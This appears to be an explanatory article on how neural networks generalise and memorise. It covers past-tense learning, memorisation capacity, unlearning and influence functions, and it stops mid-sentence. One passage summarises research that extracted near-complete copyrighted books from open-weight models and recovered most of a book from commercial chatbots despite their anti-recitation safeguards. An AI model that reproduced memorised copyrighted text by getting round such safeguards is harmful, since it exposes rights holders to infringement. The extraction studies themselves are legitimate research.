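# How models learn general principles from examples, and what their learned representations mean

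## What does it mean for a model to learn a principle from examples?

Generalisation, in machine learning, is the ability of a trained model to produce correct outputs for inputs that were not in its training data. Neural networks, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, do this often and well, although engineers give them examples and a procedure for reducing error rather than written rules of grammar or arithmetic. Researchers disagree about whether a trained network contains general rules, a very large store of examples with some way of blending them, or a mixture. The answer affects whether anything inside a language model represents what the words are about, and how well anyone can predict what a model will do in a situation that its training did not cover.

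### Networks, language models and loss

A neural network is a function, f(x; θ). The input x is an image or a text encoded as numbers, and θ is the list of parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. In computing an output, the network also computes many intermediate numbers, which make up its internal activity. This activity changes with every input, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

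A language model is a network that takes text as input and outputs only a next-token distribution, which is a probability for each token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. To generate a sentence, a program repeatedly runs the model, picks a token from the distribution, and adds it to the text.

Training adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "It is nine o'clock; in five hours it will be" and the next token is "two". If the model gave "two" a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At a probability of 0.9 it would be 0.11, and at 0.01 it would be 4.61, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its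 successive tokens, so the loss for the text is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each parameter, the computer calculates how much a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss on a batch of examples. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The computer then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. Each update is θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old), which has no term for rules. Here L is the loss and η sets the size of the step.

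Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that an experimenter can record every parameter, every gradient and all the internal activity in this process. They attribute the difficulty of understanding it to complexity, because data, task and parameters interact in ways that nobody can yet follow in full. The records are therefore available, but it is less clear what in them would count as a rule.

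### Clock sums

Suppose a table has one row and one column for each of the twelve hours on a clock face. Each cell holds the hour a clock shows after starting at the row's hour and running for the column's number of hours, so row 9, column 5 holds 2. A learner sees 100 of the 144 cells, picked at random, and the other 44 are held back.

A lookup table stores the 100 cells but has no entry for the other 44. The rule "add, then subtract 12 if the total is over 12" gives all 144. A principle or rule, in this sense, is a description that is much shorter than the list of cases it covers and also gives the answer for cases not on the list. For a twelve-hour clock, the rule is only modestly shorter than the table. For a clock with 1,000 hours, the table would have a million cells, while the rule would be the same except with 1,000 in place of 12.

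The 100 cells alone do not determine the rule. There are 12⁴⁴ ways to fill the other 44, roughly a 3 followed by 47 zeros, and all of them have the same training loss because they all match the 100 cells the learner was shown.

Memorisation means storing information about particular training examples beyond what the general pattern in the data would supply. The lookup table only memorises, but a model can both memorise and generalise. If one of the 100 cells is misprinted with a 3 instead of a 2, a network that returns the 3 there and correct sums everywhere else has memorised that cell and generalised over the others. Language models show a similar mixture, and researchers have tried to measure how much they memorise. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview for general readers, reports that when researchers change a familiar brainteaser to make its logic much simpler,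 models often give the answer to the familiar version. The overview calls this a clear case of overfitting, but adds that the damage may be limited to problems that sound like the well-known one.

### Three tests, and what they miss

The obvious test is to try the held-back cells, which a pure lookup table can't fill. But a learner can fill many of them without having learned the rule. Clock sums come out the same in either order, so a learner that copied 5 + 9 into the blank for 9 + 5 would fill nearly two thirds of the 44 blanks, on average, without doing any addition. Cells held back at random are also the same kind of cell as those in the training data. Suppose the training data came only from the 66 cells whose total is 12 or less. Plain addition would then answer every held-back cell from that group correctly and get all 78 cells outside it wrong. Those 78 are out of distribution, meaning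 that they differ in kind from the training data and are not just new. Failing a test can also mislead, because a model that gets an altered brainteaser wrong may still have a mechanism for the logic, which a memorised answer overrode.

A second test is whether the network's answers can be described more briefly than by listing the cases. If something much shorter than a list of 144 cells reproduces all the answers, the network has picked up a regularity. The description can't simply be a list of the network's parameters, because even for a small network that adds clock times, that list is longer than the table of answers. One has to look instead for the shortest description of what the function does, or find out how coarsely the parameters can be rounded before the answers change. No general method is guaranteed to find the shortest description. Length also depends on the language used,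 since "subtract 12" is short only for someone who already knows subtraction. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* acknowledges that in complex settings "simpler" is not always easy to define and can depend on the network's design and the training objective. Even a short description that fits the network's behaviour perfectly may not correspond to anything inside the network.

The remaining test is to find the part of the network that does the calculation, alter it, and check that the answers change as the rule predicts. This is the most demanding test and probably the most informative, since a stored table and a rule can produce all the same outputs in different ways. It relies on two tools that are easy to confuse.

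A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. For example, they might record the activity for every clock sum and train a probe to report whether the total went over 12. If the probe does well on sums it wasn't trained on, the activity contains that information, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. The activity also contains the two starting numbers, and a probe with enough capacity can compute the total from them itself. The network might instead get its answer by something like turning a hand round a dial, with no step at which passing 12 makes a difference.

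An intervention gives stronger evidence than a probe. Researchers change the network's internal activity and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. While the network is processing 9 + 5, they might replace the activity thought to represent 9 with the activity recorded for 10. If the hypothesis is right, the answer changes from 2 to 3. If they change the activity that the probe read as "over 12" and the answer stays the same, the probe found information that the network contains but doesn't use, at least for this task.

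Interventions also have limits. Failing to find a mechanism is only weak evidence that it is absent, because the network may spread the calculation over many units or use steps that nobody thought to look for. When researchers took apart networks trained on sums like these, they found a mechanism different from the method taught in school. A mechanism that researchers do find may produce only some of the answers, with the rest memorised. An intervention can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce, and researchers may learn little from its behaviour there about how it normally works.

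### The past-tense dispute

Psychologists first encountered this problem in children. In 1958 Jean Berko asked children for the past tense of invented verbs such as "rick". A child who answers "ricked" cannot have memorised the word, and many linguists concluded that the child must have a rule. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, set out to show that this conclusion does not follow.

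Rumelhart and McClelland's network had 460 input units, 460 output units and a connection with an adjustable weight from each input to each output. Each unit represented a combination of features from three neighbouring sounds. They trained the network on 420 verbs, and whenever an output unit was wrong, the procedure slightly raised or lowered the weights leading to it. They then froze the weights and tested the network on 86 new verbs, 72 of them regular. They scored candidate past tenses from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.2 as a response. The correct form was the only response for 48 of the 72 regular verbs, and it appeared alongside a wrong one for another 12. Six verbs, including "jump" and "soak", got no response. The network never produced the wrong version of the regular ending, which is a "t" sound in "walked" but a "d" sound in "jogged". For the irregular verb "cling", it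 produced both "clung" and "clinged".

Rumelhart and McClelland compared what the network learned to a honeycomb. A rule describes a honeycomb's shape exactly, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, and the rule isn't stated anywhere in that process. In their view, neither "a single large rule" nor "a set of rote associations" quite describes the network, because it stores its associations in the same weights, where similar ones reinforce each other.

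Two years later Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, went through the same test results and counted 24 failures out of 72, a third of the sample. This is consistent with the earlier count, because Pinker and Prince counted a verb as failed if any wrong form passed the threshold. Some of the wrong forms were very strange, such as "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured". They traced the failures to the lack of a slot for the stem in the network's design. In the rule "add -d to the stem", any stem can fill that slot, whatever it sounds like. The network had only links between particular sound features, so a new verb with unfamiliar sounds could leave it with no clear output. They also pointed out that the network could learn to reverse words, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to copy them, though no human language forms words that way.

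The objection about the slot depends on people having such a rule, which is also disputed. McClelland and Patterson describe the rule its defenders mean as one that applies to every stem alike, regardless of meaning, sound or frequency. But they report that people's regular inflection is sensitive to both sound and meaning, as a network's would be. McClelland was a party to the dispute.

Pinker and Prince accepted that networks and rules could be compatible. A network might implement rules, in which case its parts would correspond to the steps of the rule. Or it might replace rules altogether, in which case nobody could find a principled match between the parts and the steps. The disagreement is therefore about what one would find inside the network, which nobody in 1988 could do much to check in a sizable one.

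Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, also from 1988, criticized neural networks in general. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. They contrasted this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where a person could master any page without the others. (A clock-sum lookup table is a phrase book in this sense.) They argued that the natural explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. A network without such parts might be trained to handle both sentences, but it could just as well have been trained to handle only one, so its design doesn't explain why the two abilities occur together. On their account, a network that does have the parts merely implements the old symbol-processing theory. This last claim is hard to rebut by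 experiment, because any network that succeeds can be called an implementation. By 1994 a number of researchers had offered networks in reply, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

The past-tense question was a little easier to make progress on, because researchers could build a stronger network and repeat the test. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (2022) recounts that in 1993 Prasada and Pinker compared the 1986 network with people on invented verbs and found that a rule-based model fitted people better. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut thought it was unclear who had won the debate. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, then trained a more modern network on English verbs from a database of 4,039. The network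 produced each past tense one sound at a time from a probability distribution over the next sound, and training raised the log probability of the correct form, much as in a language model. It got 98.9 to 99.7 per cent of regular verbs right in the final test, which used verbs held back from training. It got only 28.6 per cent of held-back irregular verbs right, and its errors on them were forms like "throwed", which people also produce. A program that learns explicit rules got every held-back regular verb right and every irregular verb wrong, including those in its training data.

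The 1988 complaint that networks perform poorly on new cases therefore no longer holds for networks in general. Kirov and Cotterell chose not to address whether their network uses rules, remarking that any system that picks up predictable patterns could be called rule-governed. Pinker and Prince had proposed that people use two separate routes, a rule for regular verbs and memory for the exceptions. Kirov and Cotterell could not say whether their network also had two routes, because its internal computations remained opaque to them.

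## How much of the training data do the weights store?

Kirov and Cotterell could not follow the computations inside a network trained on a few thousand verbs, and a large language model is far harder to follow. Researchers can still work out whether the model could be a giant lookup table. A network has a fixed number of parameters, each of limited precision, so it can hold only a limited amount of information. Researchers can measure that limit and compare it with the size of the training data.

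### Memorisation in bits

The usual test of memorisation is to give a model the opening of a passage from its training data and see whether it produces the rest. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that this test can mislead, because a model can produce text it hasn't stored. A model that gives all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ may have memorised them or calculated them. A model asked to repeat the word "cat" a thousand times will do so whether or not that text appeared in its training data.

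They propose a measure based on entropy, written H, which is the average number of bits (answers to yes-or-no questions) that it takes to pin down something uncertain. Let X be the training data, S the true source of the data, and M the trained model. Then

unintended memorisation = H(X | S) − H(X | S, M)

where the bar means "given". The first term is the number of bits someone would still need in order to write out the training data if they already knew the source, with all its general patterns. The second is the number they would need if they also had the trained model. The difference is what the model holds about these particular examples beyond the general pattern. Morris and colleagues count everything else that the model holds about the data as generalisation.

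Entropy is an average over many possible datasets and models, but in practice there is one of each, so Morris and colleagues use the length of the shortest description of a text instead. No program can compute that length in general, but a model's probabilities give an estimate. If the model gives a text probability p, a standard compression method can store the text in about −log₂ p bits, which is the loss expressed in bits instead of natural logarithms. A second model, the reference, stands in for the true source. The estimated memorization of a single text is then log₂(p_trained / p_reference), or zero if the reference model predicts the text at least as well.

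In the misprinted clock sum, a cell that should hold 2 holds 3. Suppose a reference model that follows the rule gives the 3 a probability of 1 in 1,000, while the trained model gives it 1 in 2. The trained model's probability is 500 times higher, so it has memorised about 9 bits (log₂ 500) about that cell. For a correctly printed cell, both models give the printed value a probability near 1, so the trained model has memorised about zero bits.

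The count would also be about zero if the trained model had stored the correct cell in a table. The measure counts only information that the general pattern doesn't supply, so it doesn't distinguish between learning a rule and storing the answers that the rule would give. It also depends on the reference. Nobody has the true source of English text, so for ordinary text Morris and colleagues used models trained on much more data. A better or worse reference would change how much counts as memorisation and how much as generalisation.

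### About 3.6 bits per parameter

To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues used random data, which has no patterns to generalise from. A model can predict such data better than chance only by storing it. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, picking each token at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and each sequence carries 704 bits. They then trained small models (about 100,000 to 20 million parameters) with the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on larger and larger sets of these sequences.

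The models stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount stored levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits for each, though individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter by another method.

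Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits. That is about 0.002 bits per token, or one yes-or-no answer for every 520 tokens, which is about a page of text. The model is 400 times larger than the largest one whose capacity they measured, so applying the 3.6-bit figure to it is an extrapolation. But even if every bit of a 32-bit parameter could store training text, a model like this would hold under 0.02 bits per token, which is too little for it to be a lookup table of its training data.

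The researchers then repeated the experiment with web text, where general patterns do help with prediction. Memorisation rose with the size of the dataset until the data exceeded the model's capacity, and then fell. Predictions on unseen text got worse as the dataset approached that point and improved rapidly beyond it, a pattern called double descent. One explanation from Morris and colleagues is that a model without room to store each text separately has to reuse what the texts have in common. Models trained on the largest datasets completed passages from their training data hardly more often than unseen passages, so the researchers attribute the remaining completions to generalisation.

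They also tried to guess from a model's loss whether a given text had been in its training data. The guesses got worse as the dataset grew relative to the model. A formula fitted to the small models predicted the success rate for models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters to within about three points at the extremes, but missed by up to nine in the middle. For present-day models, with a hundred or more training tokens per parameter, the formula predicts guesses no better than chance. This prediction applies to the average text in a carefully deduplicated dataset, and developers' training sets sometimes contain more duplicates.

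### Whole books in the weights

A model that stores an average of 0.002 bits per token could store nothing about most texts and a few texts in full. *The Great Gatsby* has about 270,000 characters, or perhaps 65,000 tokens. If storing it exactly takes 3 bits per token beyond what a good general model of English supplies, the whole book takes about 200,000 bits. A model with 70 billion parameters, at 3.6 bits each, would have room for over a million such books if it stored nothing else.

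In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested whether 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had stored books in this way. They used 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks and that several developers used for training. They picked half of the 200 at random. The rest included popular titles, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta.

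Cooper and colleagues moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position they took 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the 50 tokens' probabilities, so it is tiny unless nearly every token has a high probability. If every token has a probability of 90 per cent, the product is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

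To check that this threshold excluded lucky guesses, they ran the same procedure on four books published after the models were trained. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed. In one of these books, the most probable remaining passage fell short of the threshold by a factor of about ten trillion.

On average, the models appeared to have memorised little. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, had memorised about 0.6 per cent of passages sampled from Books3. But it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, and passages covering about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter book. The table shows the share of two books that Cooper and colleagues could cover with passages above two stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

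| Model | Book | Share of the book at 1% probability or more | Share at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The training data for all three models included Books3. When the researchers gave it the first few words of *Harry Potter* and supplied the chapter headings, Llama 3.1 70B also generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

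Repetition probably explains part of the unevenness. The seven largest models all stored the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain famous quotations that appear all over the internet. Training choices also seem to matter, since newer Llama models typically stored more than older ones of similar size, even though Meta trained all of them on Books3. Cooper and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why training stores some texts and not others. Their figures are minimums. For Llama 3.1 70B, they could cover about 12.5 per cent of *Beloved* with 50-token openings and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token ones.

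Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, so their outputs are a poorer guide to what their weights contain. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). In one run per model, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so they caution against ranking the models by these numbers. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4 per cent may reflect the refusal more than what it had stored. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10 per cent or less.

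### Why a good learner stores exceptions

Some things can only be memorised, although engineers often treat memorisation as a fault. No rule gives "went" as the past tense of "go", or Paris as the capital of France. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman argued that even a learner judged only on new cases may need to memorise.

His argument starts from the fact that real data often have a long tail of many kinds of case, each very rare. Suppose one photograph in a large training set shows an unusual-looking dog labeled with the name of an unfamiliar breed. The learner can't distinguish a wrong label from the only example of a rare breed. If the label is wrong, storing it does little harm, because few future photographs will look like this one. If the label is right, storing it gives the correct answer the next time such a dog turns up. Any one rare breed hardly matters,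 but there may be thousands, which together make up a noticeable share of new photographs. A learner that ignores one-off examples gets those wrong. The argument depends on the tail being long, and it explains the storage of odd examples better than that of an entire novel, which does little to help a model predict anything else.

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) studied whether a learner can store exceptions and still get the rule right. Their paper, *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, uses a setting simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input is a list of d random numbers. For most training examples, a hidden rule multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and gives the label +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. For the remaining fraction ε, a coin flip decides the label. These are the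 "facts", and the learner isn't told which examples they are. The researchers score the learner on how often it gives the rule's label for new inputs and on how many of the coin-flip labels from training it returns.

A learner that computes a single weighted sum, as the rule does, can't do well on both the rule and the coin flips when there are many examples. If its weights match the rule exactly, it gets about half the coin flips wrong, and changing the weights to fit more of the flips moves them away from the rule.

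A more flexible learner compares each new input with every training input and adds up their votes, each scaled by a measure of similarity. Let ρ be the raw similarity of two inputs. It is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for two unrelated ones when d is large. One version of the learner uses

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where μ₁ and μ⋆ set the strength of the two terms. The ρ term carries the rule, which shows up as a faint trend across all the examples. The ρ² term almost vanishes for a new input, since a similarity of 0.01 becomes 0.0001, but it has full strength when a training input comes back. The learner can therefore use the ρ² term to correct its answer on one training example with almost no effect on new ones. In the past-tense dispute, Pinker and Prince proposed separate routes for the rule and the exceptions. Here a single formula does both jobs, although its two terms divide the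 work in much the same way.

If μ⋆ is too large relative to μ₁, the learner recalls every fact but learns the rule less accurately. If μ⋆ is too small, the learner has to give up some recall to learn the rule as accurately as possible. When the learner trains on squared error, an exact balance between the two lets it recall every fact and learn the rule as accurately as any learner of this type can. When one in ten examples is a fact, μ₁ and μ⋆ should be about equal, and μ⋆ should be larger when the proportion of facts is higher.

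Learners of this type still learn the rule slowly. With 100 times as much data, their error on new inputs falls by a factor of 10, compared with 100 for the best possible method. Giving up on recalling the facts doesn't help them learn the rule faster. Farné and colleagues prove this for squared error and conjecture it for another common loss. They leave open whether any neural network could recall the facts and also learn the rule at the faster rate.

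Farné and colleagues tried the same idea on photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels on pictures of cars, which made up 1,228 of the 6,144 training pictures. With features that a network had learned in four layers, a simple final layer recalled every random label at the setting that best classified new cats and dogs. With random, untrained features, the best setting for cats and dogs failed to recall many of the car labels. They don't claim that depth alone made the difference. The facts were also easy to set apart, because they were all pictures of cars. An irregular verb can look just like a regular one, so it is harder to store without disturbing the rule.

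### Removing memorised text from a language model

If a language model contains both stored examples and general mechanisms, it might be possible to delete one and keep the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the company Goodfire tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). Curvature describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move in a given direction. A small move in a sharply curved direction raises the loss a lot, while a larger move in a flat direction has little effect. Earlier researchers had found sharp curvature around individual memorised examples, presumably because reciting a text exactly depends on precise parameter settings.

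Averaging the curvature over many examples reverses this. Suppose one direction matters to all 10,000 examples, with a curvature of 1 for each, while another matters to only one memorised example, with a curvature of 100. The average curvature is 1 for the shared direction and 0.01 for the memorised one. So directions that stay sharp in the average should belong to mechanisms that many inputs share, and the flat directions should include those that store single examples.

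The exact calculation needs the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter. That is far too big for a language model, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation. For each weight matrix they edited, they recorded the incoming activity a and the gradient g at the output, and averaged over many tokens to get A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. The curvature is then roughly G ⊗ A, which contains every entry of G multiplied by every entry of A. They used this to split each weight matrix into components and rank them from sharp to flat. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data are public, they kept the sharpest components, enough to make up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

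The model recited 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised training passages exactly before the edit and 3.4 per cent after it. On a separate set of memorised historical quotations, the figure fell to 16.1 per cent. An earlier method, which needs examples of the text it is meant to remove, left 60 per cent of the quotations intact. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

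A similar edit to an image classifier gave a cleaner result. Merullo and colleagues had trained the classifier with random labels on a tenth of the pictures. The edit cut its recall of those labels from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent and raised its accuracy on the same pictures from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. The classifier evidently had a general mechanism that could label most of these pictures correctly, but the memorised labels had been overriding it.

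Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited language model on a range of tasks. It kept 95 to 106 per cent of its original score on logical reasoning, and 93 to 99 per cent on questions whose answers were in an accompanying text. On factual questions without such a text it kept 74 to 86 per cent, and its score fell much more on rare facts than on common ones. On mathematics, mostly arithmetic, it kept 66 to 74 per cent. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

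The edit damaged arithmetic more than factual recall, although one would expect arithmetic to count as general if anything does. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums one by one, or that it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that little else uses. Their method can't distinguish these explanations, because a direction will look flat on average whenever few inputs depend on it, whether it stores one sentence or carries out one step of addition. Because the edit is an intervention, it does show that the model needed the deleted components for arithmetic, but not what they were doing.

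### Tracing answers back to documents

Researchers can also start from the training data and estimate which documents contributed to an answer. The exact method would be to remove one document, retrain the model, and see how the answer's probability changes. For a large model, this is too expensive to do even once per question, let alone for millions of documents. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from the trained model.

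Suppose training gave document x a little extra weight. The trained parameters θ would settle in a slightly different place, and the log probability f of the answer would change. The rate of change is

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

where ∇L(x, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the document, ∇f(θ) is the gradient of the answer's log probability, and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian (H here is the matrix of second derivatives, not entropy). With a single parameter the formula is easy to follow. Say the document's loss has slope −3, so that extra weight on the document pushes the parameter up. If the curvature is 4, the parameter moves by 3/4 for each unit of extra weight. If the answer's log probability rises by 2 for each unit of the parameter, the influence is 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. A positive score means that the document made the answer more likely.

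Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, calculated these scores for two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Their approximation to the Hessian is related to the one in the Goodfire study. To test the method, they removed the highest-scoring documents from a smaller training set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

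For the main experiment, the researchers took 5 million documents from the training data, about 2.5 billion tokens. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, and simple equations. The models wrote out their working, and the researchers scored each document's influence on the whole answer.

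The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. These low figures were not simply due to answers missing from the sample. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, a search of part of the sample found documents containing answers to individual steps, but those documents were not among the most influential.

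A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence other slope questions, even though the numbers were different. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Many of the influential documents for slope questions explained how to calculate a slope, in computer code or in mathematical notation. With the larger model, at least one of these was among the 100 most influential documents for each of the 20 slope questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from documents that demonstrate them.

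The sample is a small part of the models' training data, so it may have missed rare but influential documents that contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for sums with small numbers. Some of the correlation seems to come from the layout of the working, although control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly showed no correlation. The scores also leave out the later fine-tuning and cover only part of each network. In the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for mathematics than for facts, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the models drew on a wide range of documents for procedures and a few specific ones for facts.

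Ruis and colleagues found signs of general procedures in arithmetic, while Merullo and colleagues found that arithmetic was even easier to damage than factual recall. The two studies used different models and may also have measured different parts of the task. Ruis and colleagues scored the whole written answer, most of which sets out a method. The sheep problem shows that a model can keep the right method but get the sum wrong. Plausibly, knowing which numbers to add is general and widely shared in these models, while adding them relies on a narrower mechanism, which could be a table or a specialised rule.

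### Copies in court

Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights can be a copy of the works it trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music-rights society. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both a model's outputs and the memorised works encoded in the model can infringe copyright. The ruling was under appeal when they published in January 2026. Also in November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the works it had trained on.

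Cooper and colleagues, including the law professor Mark Lemley, argue that whether a model is a derivative work of a book under US law depends on the model and the book. A derivative work need only contain a substantial amount of the original's protected expression, so Llama 3.1 70B might be a derivative work of the first Harry Potter book but not of *Sandman Slim*. US courts have so far been unreceptive to the claim that models are derivative works, and fair use might protect a model even if a court accepted that claim. If a court accepted the claim and rejected fair use, every download of the model could count as distributing a copy of *Harry Potter*.

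## Why does training find a general rule when memorising would fit as well?

A large language model has too little room to store its training data, so it has to rely on general patterns for most of its predictions. Many other networks have enough room. An image classifier, for example, often has far more parameters than training pictures and could bring its training loss close to zero by storing a label for each picture. Gradient descent has no term that favours a general rule over stored labels, yet these classifiers usually do well on new pictures.

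### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) drew attention to this puzzle in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a network with about 1.65 million parameters on the correct labels for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They then trained it again from scratch with a random label on every picture. It reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pictures both times. On new pictures, it scored 85.75 per cent after training on the correct labels and 9.78 per cent after training on the random ones, about the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

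The researchers used the same training settings, and fitting the random labels took only slightly longer. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95 per cent of a million random labels.

The usual explanation of generalisation had been limited capacity, meaning limited flexibility to fit arbitrary labels. A learner that can only draw straight lines can't separate most random labellings of a thousand points. If a line separates the real labels, that is unlikely to be luck, and the line will probably work for new points too. This reasoning doesn't apply to a network that can fit any labels. The network also had the same capacity in both runs, so capacity can't explain why it generalised in only one.

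Engineers also use regularisation, which adjusts training to discourage overfitting, for example by penalising large weights or cropping the pictures at random. Using both raised the network's score on new pictures from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, so most of its ability to generalise was there without them.

### What remains after training on wrong labels

A network classifies new pictures less accurately as the share of wrong labels in its training data grows. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) asked whether such a network has lost the general pattern or still contains it. They recorded each layer's activity for the training pictures and grouped it by the labels used in training, including the wrong ones. For each label, they found the directions in which the group's activity mainly varied. They then built a probe that gave a new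 picture the label whose directions best matched its activity.

In one test, researchers redrew 80 per cent of the labels at random, which left about 72 per cent wrong. A network trained on handwritten digits with these labels got 34 per cent of new digits right, while a probe using the network's later layers got over 80 per cent right. For pictures of clothing, the network got 25 per cent right and the probe about 75 per cent. The probe had no correct labels beyond those the network had trained on.

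This was probably possible because the correct label was still the most common one in each class. About 28 per cent of the sevens were still labelled 7, and about 8 per cent were labelled as each of the other digits. A probe that summarises whole groups can pick up the most common label, while the network was trained to match every label. When Ketha and Ramaswamy redrew all the labels, the probe lost its advantage unless they built it with the correct ones. Built that way, it reached 95 per cent on digits, but much of the learning may have happened in the probe rather than the network.

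A probe result like this one doesn't by itself show that the network could use the information. In a follow-up paper, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization During Memorization* (2026), Ketha and Ramaswamy turned a simpler probe of the last layer into new weights for the network. In many cases this improved its accuracy on new pictures without further training. They also found that the hidden ability mostly peaks early in training. These networks seem to learn a general pattern first and then fit the wrong labels without erasing it. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training first on entirely random labels can help a network learn real labels afterwards, although it can also hurt when the later layers become too specialised.

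### Why every learner needs a bias

The 44 blank cells in the clock example could be filled in 12⁴⁴ ways, all consistent with the 100 cells the learner had seen. If each way is equally likely to be correct, then each blank cell is equally likely to hold any of the twelve hours, whatever the other cells contain, and every method of filling the blanks gets one in twelve right on average. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that all learners do equally well on unseen cases when we average over every possible problem.

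A learner can therefore beat chance only if it prefers some functions to others that fit the data equally well, and only on problems that suit this preference, which is called its inductive bias. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, accept the theorems but doubt that they restrict machine learning much in practice. Nearly all of the 12⁴⁴ completions look like noise, which people rarely ask a network to learn. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems share a lot of structure and that the biases of neural networks suit it. The main proposal is that these biases consist of a preference for simple functions.

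### Why a short rule that fits is likely to generalise

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, sets out a decades-old theorem that connects simplicity to generalisation. With probability at least 1 − δ,

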